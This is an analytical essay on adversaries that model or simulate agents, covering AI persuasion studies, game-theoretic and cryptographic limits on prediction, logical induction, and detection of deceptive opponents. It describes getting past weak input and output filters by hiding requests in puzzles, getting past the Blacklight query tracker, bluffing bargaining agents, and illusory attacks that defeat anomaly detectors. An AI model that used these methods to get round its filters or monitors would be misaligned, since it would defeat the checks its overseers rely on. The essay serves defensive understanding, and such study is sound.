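*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. In the first of four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

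The AI's advantage apparently came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in the debaters' old conversations. After coaching, the debaters still couldn't type as fast as the AI, and they improved by only one point, which may have been chance.

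The AI also worked well on many kinds of people without a separate method for each. Its lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue or initially favoured the policy less.

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. This would be a very large effect for a political campaign, but someone who needs to persuade one particular opponent would still fail slightly more often than not. It is also much easier to get people to agree with a policy in a survey than to get them to, say, transfer their employer's money to a stranger.

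An adversary with a low chance of persuading each target is still dangerous when it needs to persuade only one of many. Suppose a fraudster has a 10% chance of convincing any one clerk, independently of the others. If ten clerks can each approve a payment alone, the fraudster has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of convincing at least one. If every payment needs approval from two particular clerks, the chance falls to 1%. The firm can make this change without knowing how accurate the fraudster's model is.

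### When an attack on a surrogate works on the target

In the task with the two squares, Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary against Q-learning, a simple computer method that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. They then tried each adversary on the wrong kind of target:

| Adversary trained on a model of | Tested on | Choices of the target square |
|---|---|---|
| People | The same model of people | 76.4% |
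| People | Real people | 70% |
| People | A Q-learning program | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | A Q-learning program | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | The model of people | 58.1% |

Measured from a 50% baseline, about three quarters of the effect on the model carried over to real people, but only about a fifth to a Q-learning program. Some of the effect probably carried over because both kinds of learner tend to repeat rewarded choices. The rest of each attack depended on habits that the other kind of learner didn't have. For example, people in the model's data tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary timed its rewards to fit that habit.

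An attack transfers when the surrogate and the target share the weakness the attack exploits. The attack on KataGo won a few games against other Go programs because they also misjudged rings of stones. The same seems to hold between machines and people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that small changes designed to make neural networks mislabel a picture also influence how people classify it, though far less than they influence machines.

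Tests of this kind can exaggerate how alike people and machines are. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes an image of an orange curve that a network confidently labels a volcano. The network chose from 1,000 labels, but people in such experiments usually choose from a few. If "volcano" is the only option they associate with orange, people may pick it without seeing a volcano.

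#### Searching for the model's mistakes

An adversary's model can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still predict poorly which attacks will work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 possible messages would deceive a clerk, and the model classifies any message correctly 99% of the time. It correctly flags nearly all of the 10, but it also flags about 100 harmless messages. Only about 9% of the attacks that succeed on the model would therefore succeed on the clerk, so q, as defined earlier for offline search, is 0.09.

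The rarer real exploits are, the more of the exploits an adversary finds by searching its model of the agent will come from errors in the model and fail on the real agent. The seller with the boxes avoids this problem because she makes everyone the same offer instead of searching for an exploit, and she only needs to predict which of a few options the buyer will choose.

An adversary can filter out many false findings by checking them on a second model. If that model is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, both models wrongly flag only about one harmless message, and 91% of the messages they both flag are real attacks. But two models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check may filter out far fewer false findings.

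The 99% is also optimistic, because the adversary may push the target into situations that the model's data doesn't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since they trained their networks on data from people whom nobody was trying to manipulate. To limit it, they used very small networks, with 3 to 10 units in the recurrent layer. If the first attack on people fails, they suggest retraining the model on the results and repeating the process. This would probably work, but each round requires contact with real targets, who might notice the failed attempts. An adversary with an exact copy of a program can avoid this risk by testing its attacks on the copy in private.

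### Errors in a long interaction

Prediction errors matter more when an attack takes many steps. If a model predicts each of the target's responses correctly with probability r, and the adversary plans all T steps in advance, every response goes as planned with probability r^T, assuming the errors are independent. At 90% accuracy, that probability is 35% for a 10-step plan and about 0.5% for a 50-step plan. Even at 99% accuracy, it is only 37% for a 100-step plan.

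Simulated people also tend to drift away from the person they represent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023 with 25 characters run by a language model. Without a system for retrieving memories and reflecting on them, the characters lost coherence within hours of simulated time. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that memory systems of this kind get worse over long runs, and that the characters' behaviour may become increasingly alike. This would be especially bad for an adversary targeting one victim, because its simulation of that victim would gradually come to behave like an average person. Both observations concern early systems, and newer language models may stay in character for longer.

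An adversary can stop errors from accumulating by watching what the target does. In the 100-choice task with the two squares, the network saw each choice a person made before predicting the next, so an early error didn't spoil the later predictions. In the competition on the same task, RaCaS, which adapted to each person, led people to choose the target square 69.8% of the time, compared with about 64% for its designers' best fixed schedule. The two used different strategies, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. The fixed schedule, which ignored people's choices, still produced most of the effect.

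A plan can also work despite some prediction errors if it doesn't depend on exact responses. A fraudster who wants a clerk to trust him by Friday doesn't need to predict every reply on Monday, as long as most conversations end up in the same place. The clerk's firm can make the fraud harder by requiring a particular response at a particular time, for instance by having a second person phone the supplier before the firm pays. If the fraudster is 90% sure of each of five such responses, the payment goes through 59% of the time, again assuming that the responses are independent. If the clerk tells the second person what to expect, both may make the same mistake, and the extra check protects the firm much less.

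## How much more computing power the adversary needs

An adversary can know an agent's program exactly and still face a calculation too long to finish. Suppose a player in repeated matching pennies chooses its moves with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long series of random-looking moves. The opponent knows the generator but not the seed. It can watch the player's first moves, run the generator on every possible seed, and keep the seeds that reproduce those moves.

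A 40-bit seed has 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12, possible values. The chance that a given wrong seed matches the first 60 moves is about 2^-60, so after 60 rounds the chance that any wrong seed remains is about one in a million. At 10^9 trials a second, the opponent can try every seed in about 18 minutes and then win every round. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the same search would take about 10^22 years, or 10^16 years on a million such computers.

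### What computing power can't replace

An opponent that has copied the seed can compute the moves by running the generator once, however long the seed is, so it doesn't have to search.

| What the player uses | Opponent without the player's memory | Opponent that has copied the player's memory |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-bit seed | Wins every round after 18 minutes of search | Wins every round at once |
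| A 128-bit seed | Needs about 10^22 years of search | Wins every round at once |
| A fresh coin flip each round | Breaks even | Breaks even |

Computing power and access to secrets are therefore separate advantages. A computer a thousand times faster makes up for only ten unknown bits of the seed, so a very intelligent adversary that lacks the seed may still be unable to predict the player's moves. But even a 128-bit seed keeps the player safe only if nobody can read the player's memory.

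A little access can also make a hopeless search easy. If 88 of the 128 bits leak, the opponent can find the remaining 40 in 18 minutes. A badly chosen seed makes the search easy too. A program that uses the time of day in milliseconds as its seed has only 86.4 million possible seeds, all of which the opponent can try in less than a tenth of a second.

The right measure of a secret is therefore the opponent's uncertainty about it, which information theory calls entropy. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a flip that the opponent can partly predict has less. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* extends Budinich and Fortnow's bound from the number of coin flips to entropy. If a player's strategy for n rounds of matching pennies has an entropy of n(1 − ε) bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least ε per round on average. For example, a coin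 that lands heads 89% of the time has about half a bit of entropy per flip, so the opponent can win at least 0.5 per round against a player who uses it. The opponent can in fact win 0.78 per round by betting on heads every time.

### Machines with limited memory

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much more complicated a player's strategy must be than the opponent's to gain a lasting advantage. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. For example, a machine with four states can play heads, heads, tails, heads and then repeat the sequence.

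In Ben-Porath's model, two players play the same zero-sum game forever. Before play starts, one player picks a machine with n states, and the other picks one with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. Both may pick at random, and neither sees the other's choice. Payoffs are averaged per round over the long run. The limits apply only to the machines, so the players may think as long as they like when choosing them.

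Ben-Porath proved two theorems about this contest:

- If ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the average payoff tends to the equilibrium payoff of a single round. The larger machine gains nothing in the limit.
- If Q(n) is larger than e^(c n ln n), for a suitable constant c, the larger machine can hold the smaller one to the best payoff it could secure by always making the same move.

In repeated matching pennies, a player whose machine has n states gets an average payoff of 0 in the limit against a machine with polynomially many states, even n^100. Against a large enough machine, it gets −1. An agent can likewise secure 0 against an adversary that simulates its mixed strategy, but only −1 against one that simulates its exact moves. A large enough machine therefore does as well in the long run as an opponent that sees every move in advance.

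#### Why a somewhat larger machine gains nothing

The player with the smaller machine can protect itself by flipping a coin n times beforehand and building a machine that repeats those n moves. Suppose n is 1,000 and the opponent wants to win at least 60% of the rounds in one cycle of those moves. From any given starting state, the opponent's machine can base each guess only on earlier flips, so it has a 50% chance of winning each round. Its chance of winning 600 or more of the 1,000 rounds is at most e^-20, or about two in a billion.

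The opponent's machine might start the cycle in any of its states, and one of them might fit this series of flips. If the machine has a million states, the chance that at least one of them wins 600 rounds is still at most 0.2%. With exponentially many states, some state probably fits the series, and the protection fails. Ben-Porath's proof uses the same reasoning for every zero-sum game.

#### How a much larger machine wins

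The much larger machine works through a list of all the machines its opponent could be using. It assumes it faces the first one and plays the best reply. When it loses a round it should have won, it moves on to the next machine that fits the play so far. It loses at most one round to each wrong assumption, so it eventually wins every round.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, counts n^(2n+1) × 2^n possible machines with n states in a game equivalent to matching pennies. For n = 10 this is about 10^24 machines, and an adversary using Ben-Porath's method needs about 10^25 states to work through them.

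Makarov showed that far fewer states are enough, because the larger machine only has to predict how its opponent will play while the opponent keeps losing. Machines with exactly ten states have at most 20,480 such patterns of play. Makarov's machine contains many copies of each pattern in a random order, and jumps to the next copy whenever it loses. He proved that for some order, the machine beats every n-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds, and that the number of states it needs is 2^n times a polynomial in n. For n = 10, the proof gives a machine with about 900 million states.

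No machine can do this with many fewer than 2^n states. Suppose the smaller machine repeats a cycle of n moves. To keep winning, the larger one must enter a loop of its own states that plays the same moves. After a win, each state can lead to only one next state, so two different loops can't share any states. For n = 10, there are 99 cycles that don't repeat a shorter one (counting a cycle as the same wherever it starts). Each needs at least ten states, so the larger machine needs at least 990, which is close to 2^10.

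*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) examines what happens near this threshold when players judge success by average payoff. Against a machine with k states, an opponent with 2.001^k states wins almost every round in the limit as k grows. An opponent with 1.999^k states falls only slightly short of that, so the advantage doesn't appear suddenly at 2^k. The paper leaves open how well a machine with, say, 1.5^k states can predict.

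#### Why the exponential gap is less reassuring than it looks

An opponent needs only a modest amount of memory to have an exponential number of states. A machine that repeats a fixed sequence of 1,000 coin flips needs 1,000 states, and an opponent that can beat all such machines needs about 2^1000 states. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible states. An opponent that records the 1,000 moves and notices the repetition can win from then on.

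The smaller machine needs only ten bits to keep its place in the cycle, because the moves are part of its design. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore shows that an opponent needs enough memory to store roughly as much information as the smaller machine's design contains. That requirement is an obstacle for another very simple machine, but not for an ordinary computer. The theorem concerns the number of states, not computation time, so it can't support a claim that an agent is safe from an opponent with only a polynomial advantage in speed.

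The opponent also needs time to learn. An opponent that wins all but a finite number of rounds could still lose an enormous number at the start. Neyman and Spencer report that a sufficiently large machine wins almost every round in the limit if the length of the game grows faster than k log k. Neyman had conjectured that if the length grows more slowly than this, the smaller machine loses nothing in the limit, however large its opponent is. If that is right, the player's best protection is to change its machine before the opponent has had time to learn it.

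### When the limit is on time

Ben-Porath's model doesn't count the time it takes to design the strategy a machine stores. Budinich and Fortnow instead limit how long each player can compute during the game. Their result depends on one-way functions, because the figure of 10^22 years to find a 128-bit seed assumes that the opponent has no better method than trying seeds one by one. If the opponent could run the generator backwards from the moves to the seed, a long seed would offer little protection.

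In their model, a strategy is a collection of circuits, one for each number of rounds n, whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A function is one-way if a computer can calculate it in polynomial time but these circuits almost always fail to invert it. That is, for every such collection and every c > 0, the chance that the circuits find an input with the same output as a randomly chosen input falls below n^-c once n is large enough.

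Their theorem is that one-way functions exist if and only if, for every δ > 0 and k > 0 and all large enough n, both players can use just n^δ coin flips and still be so close to equilibrium that neither could gain more than n^-k per round by changing strategy.

Mathematicians have proved that one-way functions can be used to build generators whose output no polynomial-time test can tell from real coin flips. This protects the player, because no polynomial-time opponent can beat such a generator by a noticeable margin. If one could, someone could use it as a test by letting it play against a series of unknown origin and checking whether it won a particular round. It would win half the time against real flips and more often against the generator.

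#### What the order of the conditions means

The player in this theorem chooses one generator that works against every opponent whose calculation time is polynomial in n, whatever the exponent. Budinich and Fortnow also consider a case where the opponent's limit is fixed before the player chooses a generator, which allows a shorter seed. If the opponent may take at most n^k steps for some fixed k, the player can choose a generator designed for that k, with a seed of M log n bits, where M is larger than a constant times k.

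For example, with M = 3 and n = 10^6 rounds, the seed has about 60 bits, or about 10^18 possible values. An opponent limited to n^2 = 10^12 steps can't try them all, but one that can take n^4 = 10^24 steps can. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper doesn't give the constant. A seed whose length grows like log n has only polynomially many possible values, so an opponent whose step limit is a larger power of n can try them all.

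Protection with a shorter seed requires further assumptions. Besides one-way functions, there must be a problem that a computer can solve in exponential time but that only exponentially large circuits can solve. The opponent's computing limit must be high enough for it to run its own generator, and the player with the short seed may need more computing time than the opponent. The result is also weaker, because it only brings the players within any fixed margin of equilibrium, while the margin in the main theorem shrinks as the game gets longer.

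Neither theorem shows that a particular 128-bit seed is safe, because "large enough n" could mean more rounds than anyone will ever play. Designers trust a particular generator because experts have tried to break it and failed, which is good evidence that it is secure but not proof.

An agent that cares less about later rounds needs only a limited number of coin flips, even if the game never ends and its opponent has unlimited computing power. Suppose each round counts 1% less than the one before. If the agent flips a coin for the first 917 rounds and then follows a fixed pattern, the most it can lose after that is worth less than 0.01 of a penny today.

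### Bets that a reasoner can withstand

An agent that can't finish a calculation still has to estimate the result, and an adversary may try to exploit its errors. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a reasoner that resists a broad class of such attempts. The reasoner gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more statements.

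The paper treats each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 30%, traders can buy or sell a share for 30 cents, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share every day, and after ten days a proof appears. By then the trader has risked $5, and it makes a certain profit of 50 cents every day after that.

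A trader "exploits" the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. The paper values the trader's shares under every combination of true and false statements that is consistent with what the deductive process has published so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, meaning no trader that chooses its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard for any deductive process.

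The traders can use the reasoner's current prices, so they know exactly what it believes before they bet. This makes the result relevant to an adversary that can simulate the reasoner. The result resembles the minimax theorem, under which a player can safely announce its probabilities, but it protects only against limited traders.

The paper also requires the size of each trade to change continuously with the price, which rules out a kind of diagonalization. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. It would buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, and would win whatever price the reasoner chose. Under the requirement, a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must have some price in between at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price. In effect, the trader can't react to arbitrarily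 small differences in what the reasoner believes.

#### Opponents outside the class

The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent that can do calculations the permitted traders can't. Suppose each day's bet is on whether a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digits are too far out for anyone with the reasoner's computing time to predict better than chance. The reasoner learns to price these bets at about 10 cents, which is sensible because about one digit in ten is a 7.

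An opponent with enough computing power to work out the digits buys a share whenever the digit is a 7 and sells one whenever it isn't. It gains 90 cents one time in ten and 10 cents the other nine times, an average of 18 cents a day. The reasoner might keep losing forever, because its construction protects it only against traders in the permitted class. An opponent with a list of the digits needs no computing power to make the same profit, just as a copied seed makes a search unnecessary.

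Even within the class, the guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader that wins a million dollars in the first thousand days and never wins again hasn't exploited the reasoner in the paper's sense, because its winnings don't grow without limit. An adversary that wants just one wrong payment from an agent could therefore succeed against a reasoner that fully meets the paper's standard. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly it learns, and that it doesn't make decisions.

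### Surroundings that predict the agent

An agent that acts has a further problem, because its surroundings may respond to a prediction of its choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with an offer much like the seller's two boxes. The safe option always pays ½. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. The risky option therefore pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

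A deterministic agent that knew every logical truth would contradict itself here. If it knew it would take the safe option, the risky option would be worth 1, so it would take the risky one. If it knew it would take the risky option, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the safe one. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction by asking how a limited agent should learn when it faces such offers repeatedly.

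The paper's agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The paper describes a way to build the agent as an auction in which the hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and none can bid more money than it has. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent actually gets. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and promises 1 loses 1 every time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. One that recommends the safe option and promises ½ gets back exactly what it pays.

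Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so the agent never stops testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it expects. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less reward to these tests on average. In the long run, it takes the safe option in almost every round.

#### A minimum that holds against any predictor

Suppose that in every round some option pays at least L if the agent takes it, where L may differ from round to round, and that an efficient calculation can identify both the option and L. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward is then at least the average of L in the limit. They interpret this as immunity to schemes that extract money. For example, the buyer in front of the two boxes would learn to decline if he met the offer often enough, because declining guarantees that he loses nothing.

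The minimum in this theorem holds however much computing power the predictor has, even if the environment runs the agent's program in full before every choice. Logical induction lacks this protection, because a logical inductor has to trade at the prices it sets and a stronger opponent can keep winning bets against it. The agent here can instead find an option whose value doesn't depend on the prediction.

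When two agents of this kind play a game against each other, the minimum each is sure of in the limit is the payoff it could secure by always making the same move. In matching pennies, this minimum is the payoff from losing every round. An agent can do better if one of its options is to let a coin decide and the opponent can't predict the coin, because it learns to value a random payoff at its average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of these agents can come arbitrarily close to any combination of outcomes that gives each strictly more than its minimum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation.

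The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If these hypotheses take up to g(t) steps in round t (ignoring constant factors), the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit, however slowly. g(t) steps alone are not enough if the agent faces at least two options and expects less than the maximum reward in infinitely many rounds.

This limit comes from a trick like Nesov's diagonal step. If the agent ran in only g(t) steps, one of the hypotheses could simulate it. That hypothesis could then always recommend an option other than the one the agent was about to take, and promise slightly more than the agent expected. The agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it, which the theory doesn't allow. The agent needs only a very small advantage in computing power over the hypotheses to prevent this.

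Like logical induction, the theory sets no limit on how long the agent may take to learn. The agent must also keep testing attractive promises, and it can lose at most 1 on each test. Losses from real attacks have no such limit. If someone promises a company a huge return for handing over its savings, a single test could ruin the company. The theory therefore suits small, repeated decisions much better than rare, irreversible ones.

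### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter's computing power can matter as well as the agent's and the outside world's. Many AI systems use separate filters to check what users send to a language model and what the model sends back. A filter has to be fast and cheap to run, so it usually has much less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that there are fundamental barriers to preventing harmful content with such filters, whether they check the model's input or its output. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain calculations are hard, like the assumption behind one-way functions.

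An attack can exploit a difference in computing power between a model and the filter that screens requests to it. Suppose someone hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes ten minutes to solve, and the model has ten minutes but the filter has only one second. If the filter can't tell this puzzle from one that hides a harmless request, it must either block both or let both through. The person who sends the puzzle may have less computing power than either the model or the filter, since making a puzzle can be much easier than solving it.

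The cryptographic assumption that makes a defender's 128-bit seed hard to guess can also help an attacker make a harmful request hard to detect.

The paper concludes that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. As a general claim about minds, this goes further than the mathematics, which concerns filters that treat the model as a closed box. The result doesn't rule out a guard that has as much computing power as the model or that can examine the model's internal workings. A company can also have its filter reject everything it can't read, though this will also block some legitimate requests.

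### Modest and exponential advantages

For a designer, the important difference between these protections is how much extra work it takes to keep up with a stronger adversary. Each extra bit in a secret seed adds almost no work for the player and doubles the adversary's search. If the computing power an adversary could buy doubled every year, a 128-bit seed would take 88 years to become as weak as a 40-bit seed is now, as long as nobody found a shortcut.

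Other protections fail against a much smaller advantage. A seed of M log n bits stops working once the opponent's time limit rises to a sufficiently higher power of n, and a weak filter may fail as soon as the model can solve puzzles that the filter can't. Slow password hashes have the same weakness. In these cases the defender has to keep adding computing power as the adversary does.

No known theorem gives an exponential margin to the judgment of an agent that plays Go or reads email. KataGo lost to an adversary trained with much less computing power than KataGo was. Designers who want an exponential margin have to make the harmful action depend on something that has one, such as a secret key that the agent can't read or use without an independent check. Making the agent somewhat more capable than its likely opponents isn't enough.

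## Whether an agent can notice or deter simulation

An agent might look for signs that someone has copied it, that it is a copy running in a simulation, or that an opponent is using a model of it. The evidence differs in each case. If a fraudster has stolen a clerk's old emails, the clerk would look for traces of the theft. A simulated clerk would look for flaws in its surroundings, such as a supplier whose website has only one page. A clerk already dealing with the fraudster would look for odd behavior from the fraudster.

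### Why an offline copy leaves nothing to observe

By Bayes' rule, an observation is evidence of copying only if it is more likely when a copy exists than when none does. Running a copy on another computer doesn't change what the original sees, so until someone uses what they learned from the copy, every observation is equally likely whether or not a copy exists. An agent that starts out 10% sure that someone has copied it should still be 10% sure after a year of ordinary work, however clever or watchful it is.

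Evidence that an agent is being simulated has to come from the act of copying it or from the copy's later use. A provider or network administrator may notice the copying, but the agent itself rarely can.

### Tracking repeated queries

An adversary without a copy has to experiment on the real system, which leaves a record. Some attacks on programs that label pictures need only the final label. The attacker typically starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label and changes it in small steps towards the picture they want to use, checking the label after each step. This means sending a long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers don't do.

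Blacklight, a defence that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues discuss, looks for such a series. It rounds off the pixel values and hashes the result, so that similar pictures get matching fingerprints. It then refuses pictures that resemble earlier ones too closely. Other researchers got past it by adapting existing attacks to try out possible next steps and continue only with those that Blacklight lets through, so each refusal helps the attacker learn what the defence looks for. Blacklight could hide its refusals by returning an ordinary-looking answer, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues expect that attackers would find a way to detect this.

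An attacker can also rotate or shift each picture, which may change the fingerprint without changing the label. These disguises interfere with the small changes the attack depends on, so staying hidden usually makes the attack less efficient. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn the best balance between stealth and efficiency by trial and error. They report no success rates, so their paper supports the claim that attackers can get past a fixed tracker, but not any estimate of how much efficiency they lose.

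A company that rents out a language model can use the same idea to look for customers who are rehearsing prompt injections. The Blacklight results don't carry over directly, because they concern images. Text is probably harder to track, since an attacker can reword a message completely and keep its purpose, and honest security testers send messages similar to an attacker's. Anthropic has had banned customers return under new accounts, which suggests that even successful detection may only slow an attacker down.

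### Noticing an opponent that doesn't fit

When an adversary acts on its model of an agent, the agent can observe those actions, even if it can't understand them. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) propose a way for a limited agent to use these observations. (An IPOMDP is a standard mathematical model of agents that form beliefs about each other's beliefs.) The paper's agents have levels that reflect how deeply they model others. A level −1 agent only reacts, a level 0 agent assumes that others are at level −1, a level 1 agent assumes that they are at level 0, and so on. An agent can't correctly model an opponent at a higher level than its own, but that opponent can simulate the agent and exploit it.

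The main test is a bargaining game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit that way, and if not, both get nothing. A level 0 receiver knows of greedy senders, who start close to zero and offer more when refused, and random senders, who choose their offers at random. The receiver benefits from refusing a greedy sender's low offers, but does best against a random sender by accepting every offer.

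A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender wouldn't make, and then offers very little. The receiver keeps believing the sender is random because a random sender is as likely to make this series of offers as any other. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender demanded.

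The receiver overlooks how strange the offers are as a whole. A random sender's offers average 0.5 in the long run, and would average 0.1 or less over twelve rounds in fewer than one game in a million. This is true even though twelve offers of 0.1 are no less likely than any other particular series.

#### The detector and the deterrent

Alon and colleagues give the receiver two tests for this kind of strangeness. In the first, the receiver simulates each kind of sender it knows 200 times and compresses each series of offers with the program gzip. If the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, they aren't typical of that kind of sender. For example, a long run of identical low offers compresses too much. In the second test, the receiver compares its total earnings with what it would have earned in the simulated games.

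If a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it faces something outside its model and refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts both players, but a sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusal and has a reason not to provoke it. The threat would not deter a sender that lacked this ability.

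With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But a smaller gap doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Without the detector, the receiver got about 0.1 per round from a deceptive sender. Against a sender who would accept little more than 0.1 for itself, the best settings doubled the receiver's earnings, while some others cut them by more than half. Against a sender who insisted on at least 0.5, the receiver got more than 0.1 only with the loosest settings. With the others, the game broke down early and both sides earned little.

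#### False alarms

Stricter settings also make the receiver reject more honest senders. At one setting, the earnings test accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A random sender falls outside that range 60% of the time on a single check, and would still fall outside a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile 20% of the time. The receiver repeats the check every round and never readmits a sender it has ruled out. In the simulations, the chance of wrongly breaking off with a random sender was below one half at the loosest settings and close to 1 at the strictest.

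Even with the loosest settings, these errors cut the receiver's average earnings against a random sender from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. The detector therefore loses the receiver at least 0.1 per round against a random sender and gains it at most about 0.1 against a deceptive one. By these figures, it makes up for this loss only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders. Alon and colleagues accept that the detector is too aggressive. It can even flag a partner for being unexpectedly generous. They suggest that it report a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no.

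#### An adversary that knows the detector

The deceptive sender in these simulations knew exactly how the detector worked. It varied its offers so they wouldn't compress too well, and it gave away enough to keep the receiver's earnings within the accepted range. When staying within that range no longer benefited it, it let the detector trigger. An adversary can therefore avoid detection for a while, but it has to give up part of its gain.

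This result depends on the harm being spread over many rounds. If a fraudster behaves perfectly for eleven rounds and empties the victim's account in the twelfth, the alarm goes off only after the money is gone. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss a perfect imitation and would also need to guard against a last-minute betrayal.

#### The zero-sum game

The second experiment is a zero-sum game, also of twelve rounds. It starts with a random choice between two payoff tables. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each number in the table is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

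| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows that the game uses Table 1. The column player has to guess the table from the row player's moves, because neither player sees the payoffs until the end. A simple row player chooses the top row, which averages 2 across the columns, compared with two thirds for the bottom row. The column player infers that the game uses Table 1, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. A level 1 row player instead starts with the bottom row to suggest Table 2. The column player then chooses the left column and loses 4 a round. In the simulations, this bluff put the row player about 7 points ahead on average.

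A level 2 column player recognizes the bluff and chooses the right-hand column, so the row player loses 2 each time. The row player can't model an opponent that reasons this deeply, so it attributes the unexpected replies to chance and keeps losing. With the detector, it notices that the replies aren't typical of any column player it knows and switches to the row with the best worst case, which is the top row in Table 1. The column player's best response is the middle column, and both get 0.

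The row player has a safe move that loses nothing, so it recovers its guaranteed minimum without understanding how its opponent beat it. The receiver in the bargaining game has no such move, since refusing every offer earns less than accepting the low ones. An alarm is therefore much more useful to an agent with a good fallback, such as a clerk who can hold a suspicious payment for a day with little harm.

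### Attacks built to look normal

A detector that compares events with a model of normal events fails if the adversary can make everything the agent sees look normal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that control simulated machines while an adversary changes what the programs observe. In one task, the program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

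Earlier attacks altered each observation separately to do as much damage as possible, so consecutive observations don't fit together. A cart, for example, seems to jump sideways. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next observation and raised an alarm when the observation the agent received differed too much from the prediction. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary runs, and it caught nearly all of the earlier attacks.

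A "perfect illusory attack" avoids this by showing the program a different but equally plausible course of events. Suppose the pole is as likely to start out leaning left as right. The adversary can show the program a mirror image of the true starting position, then simulate how that false pole would respond to each push and show the program the result. The program sees the simulated pole stay balanced, while its pushes act on the real pole and make it fall over.

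The program's observations have exactly the same probabilities as in an ordinary run, so no statistical test can find the attack, even with unlimited data. Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that some environments don't allow such an attack. For those, they trained an adversary to do damage while keeping each observation close to what would be expected from the previous one. In theory, a good enough test could detect this weaker illusion, but their detector rarely did.

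An adversary does somewhat less harm if it stays hidden. On a scale where 100% is the most harm done by any of the attacks compared, one standard earlier attack averaged 87%, the weaker illusion 67% and the perfect illusion 57%. But if detection stops an attack completely, the earlier attack does almost no harm and the weaker illusion does the most on average. Existing methods of making the programs more robust reduced the harm from the illusions only a little.

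Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether each system was the same as one they had seen before. They easily spotted the earlier attacks but called the weaker illusions suspicious about as often as normal videos. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell these illusions from normal videos.

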